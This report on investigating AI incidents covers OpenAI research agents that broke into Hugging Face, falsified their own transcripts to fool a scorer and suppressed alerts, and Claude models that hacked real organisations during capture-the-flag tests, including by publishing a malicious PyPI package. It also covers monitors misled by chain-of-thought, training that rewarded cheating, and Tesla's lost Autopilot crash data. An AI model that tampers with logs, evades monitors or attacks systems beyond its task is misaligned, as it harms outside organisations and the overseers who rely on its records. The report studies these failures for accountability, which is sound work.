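The agents thought that a scorer would read their transcripts, so they had a motive to change records that investigators normally treat as neutral. At least 20% of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had succeeded, so that the transcript shows an action or result different from what took place.

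All the examples the team found were small tests and easy to spot. None hid anything important, and the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer rather than a person. But a more skilful forgery would be harder to detect. The search also missed at least one case that the team had found by other means, so the true share is probably somewhat higher than 7%. Many agents also wanted to delete earlier entries. The team saw no sign that any had done so by 13 July, but could not rule it out.

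OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes tried to erase or alter records, but reports that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the 96 transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found the false entries in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them, which they distinguish from the local logs that agents could edit.

Perhaps the graders and monitors read a different log, or perhaps OpenAI means something narrower. A falsified transcript can be an exact copy of what the agent received from its tools, even if what it received was untrue. In that case nobody altered the log, but an investigator who relied on it would still be wrong about what the computer had done. METR's team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was out of scope, so the two documents do not settle the question.

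The best protection is a separate record that the agent cannot influence. Hugging Face's logs partly served this purpose. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, The Decoder reported. The transcripts match the company's account of when it shut the agents out. Victims will not always have such good logs or be willing to share them.

### A model that nobody could run

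Before the investigators arrived, OpenAI had locked down the research model's weights by 23 July and stopped all use of the model two days later. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and that its own researchers could not use the model either.

OpenAI had good reason to do this, because the model had just led an attack on another company and staff were still working out what it had done. Encryption also preserves the weights, so someone may be able to study them later. But for the investigators, an encrypted model was no more useful than a retired one. They could not rerun the same impossible task without a message board, or with an explicit instruction to stay inside the test environment, and count how often the model still looked for a way out.

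Comparisons between agents can replace some of these experiments. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents with different tasks and reasoning budgets. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board, and most of the tasks discussed there were ones that no model had solved. These patterns support the idea that persistence and impossible tasks combined to cause the trouble. But such comparisons can only show the effects of things that happened to vary in July, and the agents influenced one another, so they are not independent cases.

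After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the software and system prompt of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI describes the result as preliminary and does not name the model. Unless the company ran the test in the few days before it sealed the research model, it tested a different model.

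One compromise would be to let a few approved people run a sealed model on an isolated system, but the isolation could fail. OpenAI had wrongly thought the ExploitGym system was isolated.

### Tracing the behaviour back to training

METR's team could not study training, but OpenAI could, because it had kept the outputs of old training runs. Its staff reviewed chains of thought, actions and final answers from millions of stored runs. They looked for earlier signs of the behaviour they had seen in July, including cheating, probing of surrounding systems and unauthorised contact between agents.

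They found cases in which training had rewarded such behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Another had to set a particular update time on a post on a test social network, but its tools had no option for this. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

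The reviews also found that cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that out-of-bounds probing increased during one of the runs behind the research model. In one such run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this communication grew out of training with an official collaboration tool, which taught models that working with other agents is worthwhile. During part of the research model's training, agents also had an improvised message board and a way onto the internet.

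OpenAI had used much the same method to trace ChatGPT's goblins to a reward, and the method has the same weakness here. The evidence makes it likely that the research model learned to cheat and probe during training. It does not show which rewards mattered most, or whether the break-in would have happened without them. The ablations METR proposed could help answer these questions, but OpenAI reports none, and no outsider has checked its figures.

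The reviews depended on OpenAI keeping the full text of its training runs. Staff improved their searches after the incident, once they knew what to look for. If the company had kept only scores and summaries, staff could not have gone back and searched the text again.

### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem well before July. On 12 May an agent left a note on the package server asking for a file it needed for its task. By 26 May agents had found a way to reach the internet through the server. Around that time an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access.

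On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the server failed, and responders discovered that somebody or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They replaced it and blocked the routes they knew about. They let the cyber tests resume on 7 July, and agents had a new message board running the next day.

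Responders identified the message board on 27 June, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it in early July or understand the significance of the communication between agents. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says it is reviewing how it handles such incidents. It does not explain why the finding did not reach those leaders.

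The logs may not record why the on-call staff thought the run could safely continue, whom they told, or whether the team that had noticed the board in May heard about the June alert. The people involved could probably answer these questions today, but OpenAI's response was outside the scope of METR's interviews, which were about the agents' behaviour and the datasets.

### AI analysts in place of builders

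The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long, so three people could not have read 1,300 of them in six days. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. They used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, which also raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third. They think the investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in that time without AI.

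The AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the falsified records altogether. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and did not highlight the most important findings. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

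The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had sent malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second analyst review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the action.

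GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so using it as an analyst created a conflict of interest. The team noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that they would have caught any. Using another company's model would have reduced the conflict, though OpenAI might not have wanted to share its transcripts with a competitor.

With enough money and checking, AI analysts can replace many human readers, but they are a poor substitute for the people who built the model, who know things that aren't in the transcripts. OpenAI's researchers explained how they had selected the datasets. One helped examine about 18.8 million other entries from the server to confirm that they contained no more messages. Another said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why the agents were so willing to take orders from strangers. OpenAI's review of training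 also suggests this.

The investigation left at least one question open, even with the model's builders nearby. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the leading coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut them down, but their report does not identify it. If they could not identify it within six weeks, an investigator who starts years later has little chance of doing so unless a log recorded the shutdown.

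The investigators also had trouble keeping track of their evidence. They could consult the data only at OpenAI's offices but did much of their writing elsewhere. They admit that they no longer remember some of their early searches, and that they lost track of which agent wrote one of the passages they cite.

### Who controls the evidence

METR took no payment apart from the credits, and OpenAI told the team that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted. However, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report, except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

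The investigators also disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

An obvious criticism of these terms is that the company under investigation chose the dates, supplied the data and could make cuts to the report. To its credit, OpenAI did more than it had to. On 3 August the team offered it a choice between supplying broader data and publishing with a clear statement of the gaps. OpenAI chose to publish, because collecting the data would take substantial time. But after the team had shown how incomplete the first set was, OpenAI gathered a much fuller one and invited the investigators back. METR could not have forced it to do this, and the next company may not do the same.

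Public authorities have stronger powers. Also on 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts from 14 other states asked OpenAI to preserve all materials on the break-in, the research model, the company's internal investigations and any similar incidents. The request went well beyond METR's scope, covering concerns that anyone had raised about safeguards and materials on every member of staff who was involved or knew about these matters. The attorneys general warned that failing to preserve the materials could lead to sanctions for spoliation (destroying evidence or failing to keep it), and demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers.

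By then OpenAI had wiped and reinstalled the machines that it knew the agents had compromised, and had begun to rebuild other systems. Those repairs were urgent, but repairs like these destroy any evidence on a disk that nobody has copied first, and a later request to preserve records can't recover it.

Alabama's Attorney General announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August 2026 (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*). California sued the company on 16 November. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the state wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from practices the state considers risky. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and pointed to the reports it had helped to make public.

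California's case is about safeguards, but old records could decide part of it. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Whether it was foreseeable depends partly on what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, so the alert of 27 June and the advice to let the run continue may matter more in court than anything the agents wrote. The monitoring records may need checking too. Boone reports that the attorney general's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

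## Anthropic's search of old test transcripts

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents within days. Nobody at Anthropic noticed when the company's Claude models broke into other organisations' systems earlier in 2026. Anthropic found out later by searching transcripts it had kept.

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted the search. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff started on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day, once they saw that some models might have reached the internet. By the next day they had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs. They contacted the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two they had reached by 30 July had not detected anything. In August staff found a fourth incident, from January. The company disclosed it on 9 September in *An alignment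 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

### What the models did

All four incidents took place in tests that an outside company, Irregular, had built for Anthropic. In these capture-the-flag tests, a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve secret information. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but did not say which systems it should leave alone. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test environments did have internet access, and neither company knew.

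In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable by giving it an address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end the test, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It then searched more widely, found a password on an outsider's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. While doing this, it tried to give up seven more times.

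In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with almost the same name. The model collected credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In one run it also deleted a user's account.

Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's instructions telling employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site where most programmers get Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into its owner's live database. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package within an hour.

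The last of the four models was an internal research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, so the model searched for the target elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

### Keeping transcripts and finding the right ones

Anthropic had not read most of these transcripts when the tests finished. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The record of the January break-in therefore went unread for about seven months. In March, during that time, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and suspected that the model had further worrying behaviours that nobody had detected. METR was also somewhat reassured that Opus 4.6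 had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The break-in happened in testing, so this was still true, but METR would surely have wanted to know about it.

Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. If it had deleted test transcripts on the same schedule, the January transcript would have been gone by early March, and probably nobody would have learned of the incident.

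But keeping the transcript did not ensure that anyone would find it. The July search covered runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. To disclose incidents quickly, the company used an agentic search, in which AI agents choose where to look instead of checking every file. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic does not explain where it had stored them or why the agents missed them.

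The search was probably harder because Anthropic had no reliable list of the runs with internet access. Its prompts described the tests as offline, so staff had to work out afterwards which ones had been online. A complete list of the runs in Irregular's environments might have led them to the January transcript sooner, because the early Opus 4.6 had reached the internet by the same route as the research model.

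Anthropic staff found the missing set in August, while assembling transcripts for METR. OpenAI had also produced a much fuller set of transcripts after METR's investigators showed how incomplete the first one was. Neither company had found these gaps before it prepared records for outsiders.

Anthropic then searched a much wider set of roughly 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. This time it began by scanning the text for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", though there may have been milder ones.

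The search found the four known cases again, which was a useful but easy check because staff already knew what those cases looked like. A model that reads the transcripts can also be misled by the reasoning in them. When Anthropic tried one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's chain of thought kept describing the environment as a simulation. With the chain of thought removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But the monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not written about the harm it was causing. Anyone searching old transcripts should probably do it twice, with and without the model's reasoning.

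Anthropic encouraged other AI developers to run similar searches. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

### How the explanation changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. By Anthropic's account, the models accepted the information in the prompt and, "arguably reasonably", mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The company was also encouraged that its newest model, the research model, had stopped when it identified its target as real.

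By 31 August Anthropic had added two faults in the models to its explanation. The models may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them carry on, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic still listed several unanswered questions, including whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real. In September it concluded that both faults were present and called them biased reasoning and recklessness. It also conceded that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based only on what Claude had said.

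Anthropic's staff had the same transcripts of the first three incidents as in July. They read them more closely, but got most of the new evidence by running the models again. They restarted a transcript partway through, changed something the model had seen, and let the model continue many times, sometimes with another Claude model simulating the tools' responses.

In the most informative experiment, staff restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the malicious package and added signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of them, much the same as before. If it had attacked because it falsely believed the target wasn't real, as Anthropic thought in July, weakening that belief should have made an attack less likely. When staff added a line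 explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Anthropic also showed the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. This gap is weaker evidence of bias, because the copies had not seen the rest of the transcript, including the prompt that ruled out internet access. A model that trusted the prompt had some reason to read realistic details as part of a good simulation, and Anthropic had pointed out in July that such tests often include them.

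The reruns also undermined the most encouraging finding from July. When staff restarted the research model at the point where it had stopped its attack, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so it had probably stopped by luck the first time. Nobody could have learned this from the single transcript.

Opus 4.7 had written plainly that its target was real, but it carried on because it assumed it had permission and rarely questioned this. In reruns, it acted against the company about 69% of the time, and a record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference. A banner forbidding access cut the rate to about 23%, and most of the remaining cases involved only reading. An explicit ban from the operator stopped the behavior completely.

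Anthropic's revised explanation puts more of the blame on its own models than the first did. It is more credible because it is less flattering to the company, but Anthropic was still judging itself. It relied heavily on AI models to classify the results, and staff could not check every result by hand. The company has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can test its reading of that case. It has kept the other transcripts private to protect the organisations involved.

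The September post contained small errors even though the records were available. It first said that PyPI had taken about 90 minutes to remove the package and that the research model had got into several neighbouring systems. The next day, Anthropic corrected these figures to under an hour and one system. Its July report had given roughly the right time and described only one break-in.

### How often the models did it again

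Anthropic also restarted each model just before its harmful action and measured how often it went ahead. Mythos 5 did so in about 77% of these reruns, Opus 4.7 in about 83% and the research model in nearly all. These reruns lasted a single turn and used a different measure from the experiments above. Newer models mostly did better when given the same transcripts. Opus 5 never went ahead with Mythos 5's plan, but it nearly always continued the research model's attack.

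When a transcript is restarted partway through, the model's earlier actions make it more likely to continue the same behavior. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic therefore also ran re-enactments from the beginning in simulated environments.

In one set of simulations, models faced a capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Anthropic reports how often, out of 150 runs, models took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into an outsider's system. A second set gave models ordinary technical work, such as software engineering, that they could not finish without testing or breaking the limits of their environment.

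| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test | Attempt to get out of the environment during technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the first column, but the percentages do not measure how often these models would do harm in ordinary use, because an AI auditor ran the simulations and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Also, whenever Mythos 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had treated at least part of the situation as fake, correctly, since it was in a simulation. Better design can reduce this problem but not remove it, because Anthropic would have to let the models attack real systems to recreate the original conditions exactly.

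Anthropic could evidently still run the early version of Opus 4.6, because it questioned the model at points in the January transcript. The model answered 79% of the time that the machines it was attacking had been built for the exercise, and the rest of the time that they were real systems taking part. It always claimed to have permission. But Anthropic did not restart the model to see whether it would repeat its actions, and the simulated tests do not include it. The company explained that it had found this incident much later than the others, and that the model was older, with a significantly different mix of training tasks.

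When Anthropic gave the research model a way to end its task without penalty, the model gave up in every rerun within four turns of finding that its target had gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to quit and could not. Rerunning it with a working quit command would be particularly useful, because it might show that Anthropic's broken software was a large part of the cause.

### Looking for the root cause

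Anthropic searched its training records for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement learning runs, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or program was only a simulation. Many of these runs involved faulty tasks in which the intended solution was unavailable. But these excuses became less common as training went on, so the rewards do not seem to have consistently reinforced them.

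Anthropic also reran part of Mythos 5's training, which OpenAI does not report doing for ChatGPT's goblins or the Hugging Face break-in. Staff started from a checkpoint saved midway through reinforcement learning and added more tasks that reward a model for respecting limits, such as impossible tasks where the right response is to stop. The retrained version averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. This is good evidence that such training reduces the bias, though it does not show where the bias came from.

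Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early examples of these tasks and one without. It chose the version without them, mainly because employees found it much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. A later investigator with both sets of weights could compare their behavior, but would need notes or former staff to find out why Anthropic chose the worse-behaved version.

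### METR's investigation

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks. The two sides can agree to extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

The July plan also included "sampling access to the relevant models", which would let METR run them. Anthropic's September summary of the agreement does not mention this access. Without it, METR could check how Anthropic read the transcripts but could not repeat the experiments that changed the explanation.

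By 5 December METR had apparently published no findings on the incidents, though it had published other work on Anthropic. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) five days after the announcement, but they had taken on the work before it and relied only on the company's internal risk report from August.

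Those redactions can be extensive. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still disclose the redactions and give its main conclusions about risk. If the same terms apply to the four incidents, the public may learn METR's conclusions without being able to see why METR reached them.

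## The Tesla Autopilot crash data recovered years later

Anthropic found its oldest break-in about seven months after it happened. It took five and a half years for anyone to recover the main record of what a Tesla's software had been doing in a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, although Tesla had received a copy on the night of the crash.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction on Card Sound Road in Key Largo. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, which steers within a lane and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot limits the car to 45 mph on such roads, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The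 car went through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. Whether Tesla was also at fault depended partly on what its software had detected and how it had responded. Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, Angulo sued in 2022, and the court combined their cases as Benavides v. Tesla.

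### What the car recorded and sent

The same court's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what normally happens to the data after a crash. The car's computer gathers it into a single package, called a snapshot, and sends it wirelessly to Tesla. Tesla's servers unpack the snapshot and index it under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip. Tesla can then produce an augmented video, which shows what the software was detecting, processing and commanding before the crash.

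Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post investigation, that McGee's car uploaded its snapshot immediately after the crash and that Tesla's system sent back an automatic confirmation. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, or marked it for deletion, as Teslas normally do. Unlinking usually removes a file from the computer's list of files but leaves the contents in storage until something else overwrites them. After that, Tesla had the only copy that anyone could open in the ordinary way.

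### What Tesla told the police and the plaintiffs

About two months after the crash, Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol took two parts of the wrecked car to a Tesla service centre, where one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged a meeting. He brought the media control unit, which runs the central screen, and the Autopilot control unit, which held the snapshot. A technician plugged the media unit into another Tesla and copied some data to Riso's thumb drive. Riso later told the jury that, before handing the drive back, the technician said the data was corrupted.

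The technician stated under oath that he had never switched on the Autopilot unit. Tesla withdrew his testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the unit had transmitted data during the visit. Without that evidence, investigators could not have checked what the technician remembered.

The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data and an augmented video in May 2023. Tesla found footage from the forward-facing camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. Its staff had searched for the identifiers of the Autopilot computer and the trip, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot. In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to produce any further logs and augmented videos that existed. In May Tesla told the court it had no more log data. It also told the plaintiffs that it did not have the car's control units, because it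 understood that the police were keeping them.

### How an outsider recovered the snapshot

The police still had the units, and the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained them in August 2024. The lawyers then turned to a self-described hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their data.

Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held, but the hacker strongly objected. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, explained that the unit starts automatic processes when it powers up and may update its software. Any of these could have overwritten the deleted snapshot. This could also have happened at the service centre in 2019, since the unit must have had power to transmit data.

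After long negotiations, Tesla agreed to let the hacker extract the data himself. He worked from a forensic copy, which duplicates everything in storage, including data marked for deletion. In October 2024, in a Starbucks near Miami airport, he opened the copy on his laptop. Within minutes he found the crash data and confirmed that Tesla had received the snapshot. He spent the next few days turning the data into an augmented video.

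### What the software had detected

In the video, the software detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It also plans a path straight through the parked Tahoe. By the trial, both sides accepted that the car had detected a stop sign, the line at the junction, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The car had not warned McGee about any of these or applied its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash and displayed an alert, but the car gave no reason for the shutdown.

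This rules out the simplest explanation, that the software failed to detect the obstacles. Ezell and colleagues could not rule out the equivalent explanation for EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The snapshot was less useful for explaining why the car did not brake. Tesla says that emergency braking in 2019 responded only to hazards in the car's own lane, and that no car then on sale could have avoided this crash. The two sides also disagreed about whether McGee had disabled the emergency brakes by pressing the accelerator. Even Moore, the plaintiffs' expert, had never firmly concluded that the brakes should have engaged. An investigator would need the software's design and settings to resolve this, because a record of one crash shows only what the software did.

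Both sides claimed that the video supported them. Joel Smith, a lawyer for Tesla, argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. McGee had acknowledged that an attentive driver could see the junction from at least 1,000 feet, which is about 11 seconds away at 62 mph. By the frame that shows the Tahoe at 170 feet, he had less than two seconds left. Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, argued that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending. Both arguments could be right, since a driver can be careless and a warning system inadequate in the same crash.

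Tesla's other records showed that McGee had a history of misusing Autopilot. In the three months he owned the car, it gave him 23 "strikeouts" for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

### Whether Tesla hid the data

Tesla eventually admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding it and trying to destroy it. They asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter a default judgment, which would have decided the case against Tesla without a trial on liability. Failing that, they asked her to treat the car as defective. Tesla replied that its staff had searched diligently and made an honest mistake. Smith told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy", and blamed a "perfect storm" of circumstances.

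Bloom rejected both requests in April 2025. She accepted that Tesla could have searched more carefully, but was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She found that the company had been negligent and ordered it to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of obtaining and testing the snapshot.

An engineer who managed part of the Autopilot team testified that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on the company's database, which is hard to reconcile with an innocent mistake. Tesla (2025) countered in a post-trial motion that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data. Both statements could be true if somebody removed the index entries but left the underlying files. That would also explain why the search failed, but Bloom made no such finding, and an employee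 could have removed the entries for an innocent reason.

The plaintiffs helped Tesla avoid a harsher penalty by recovering the snapshot. Before entering a default judgment, a court must find that the failure was wilful or in bad faith, that it harmed the other side, and that a lesser penalty would not be enough. Bloom found no bad faith. She found no significant harm to the plaintiffs' case either, because they had the data three months before the trial. If they had never recovered it, the harm would have been much greater, but they probably could not have proved that Tesla had the data.

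### The verdict and the appeal

The jury heard three weeks of evidence and reached its verdict in August 2025, more than six years after the crash. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* divides that share into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

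Nobody outside the jury knows how much the dispute over the data contributed to the award. Tesla complained that the plaintiffs had called three witnesses solely to testify about it. After the jury heard this evidence, Bloom ruled it irrelevant to punitive damages but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, told the press she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Tesla had a motive to emphasise this, because it was seeking a new trial on the grounds that the evidence had unfairly influenced the jury.

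In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) quotes her as saying that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

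Florida's attorney general also filed a brief in July, supported by Alabama and Georgia. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the states want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That would reduce them to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

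### Who else can obtain a copy

Plaintiffs have to prove that a product was defective, so missing evidence tends to help the manufacturer. Smith told the jury that Tesla would "never think about hiding" this snapshot, because it showed that McGee had time to react. But a company can benefit without hiding or destroying anything if it stops looking after a reasonable search fails. The people suing it have a stronger reason to keep looking.

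Courts can punish a company that withholds evidence, but the punishment may come late. In a separate Florida case over a death, a judge ruled in October 2025 that Tesla had deliberately disregarded two 2023 orders to hand over evidence. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla produced 123,000 pages of test reports and related material on 25 July 2025, four days before the hearing on sanctions. Electrek appears to have confused this ruling with the Key Largo case, in which Bloom found only negligence.

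The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case could check Tesla's claim because the police had kept the car's computer for five years and someone outside the company knew how to read it. Future plaintiffs may not be able to do the same. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening its control over crash data and that he could not extract the same data from a car that crashed today.

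People harmed by a chatbot usually have even less evidence, perhaps only a saved conversation, because the model runs on the company's servers. A business that uses someone else's model can at least keep its own logs of what it sent and received.

The plaintiffs compared one of the car's control units to an aircraft's black box, but aviation rules depend much less on the manufacturer. Airliners must carry recorders that can survive a crash. After an accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, takes the recorders and reads them in its own laboratory. The airline and the manufacturer may help interpret the data, but investigators do not need either company to find it.

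American law also limits the use of the NTSB's findings in lawsuits. Midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* summarises a July 2025 ruling that cites an earlier decision, according to which federal law "flatly prohibits" admitting the agency's accident reports in civil cases. The rule resembles a blameless postmortem in that it separates finding the cause from deciding who should pay.

The NTSB investigates some car crashes too. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports on a Texas crash in which a Tesla hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. The agency found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot. This finding helps Tesla, and it is more convincing coming from the NTSB than from the company.

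## How long records must be kept and when they must be deleted

Chatbot users have no equivalent of the car computer that the police kept in the Tesla case. The company deletes its own record of their conversations after a certain time, called the retention period. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to stop deleting most ChatGPT conversations.

### The order to keep deleted conversations

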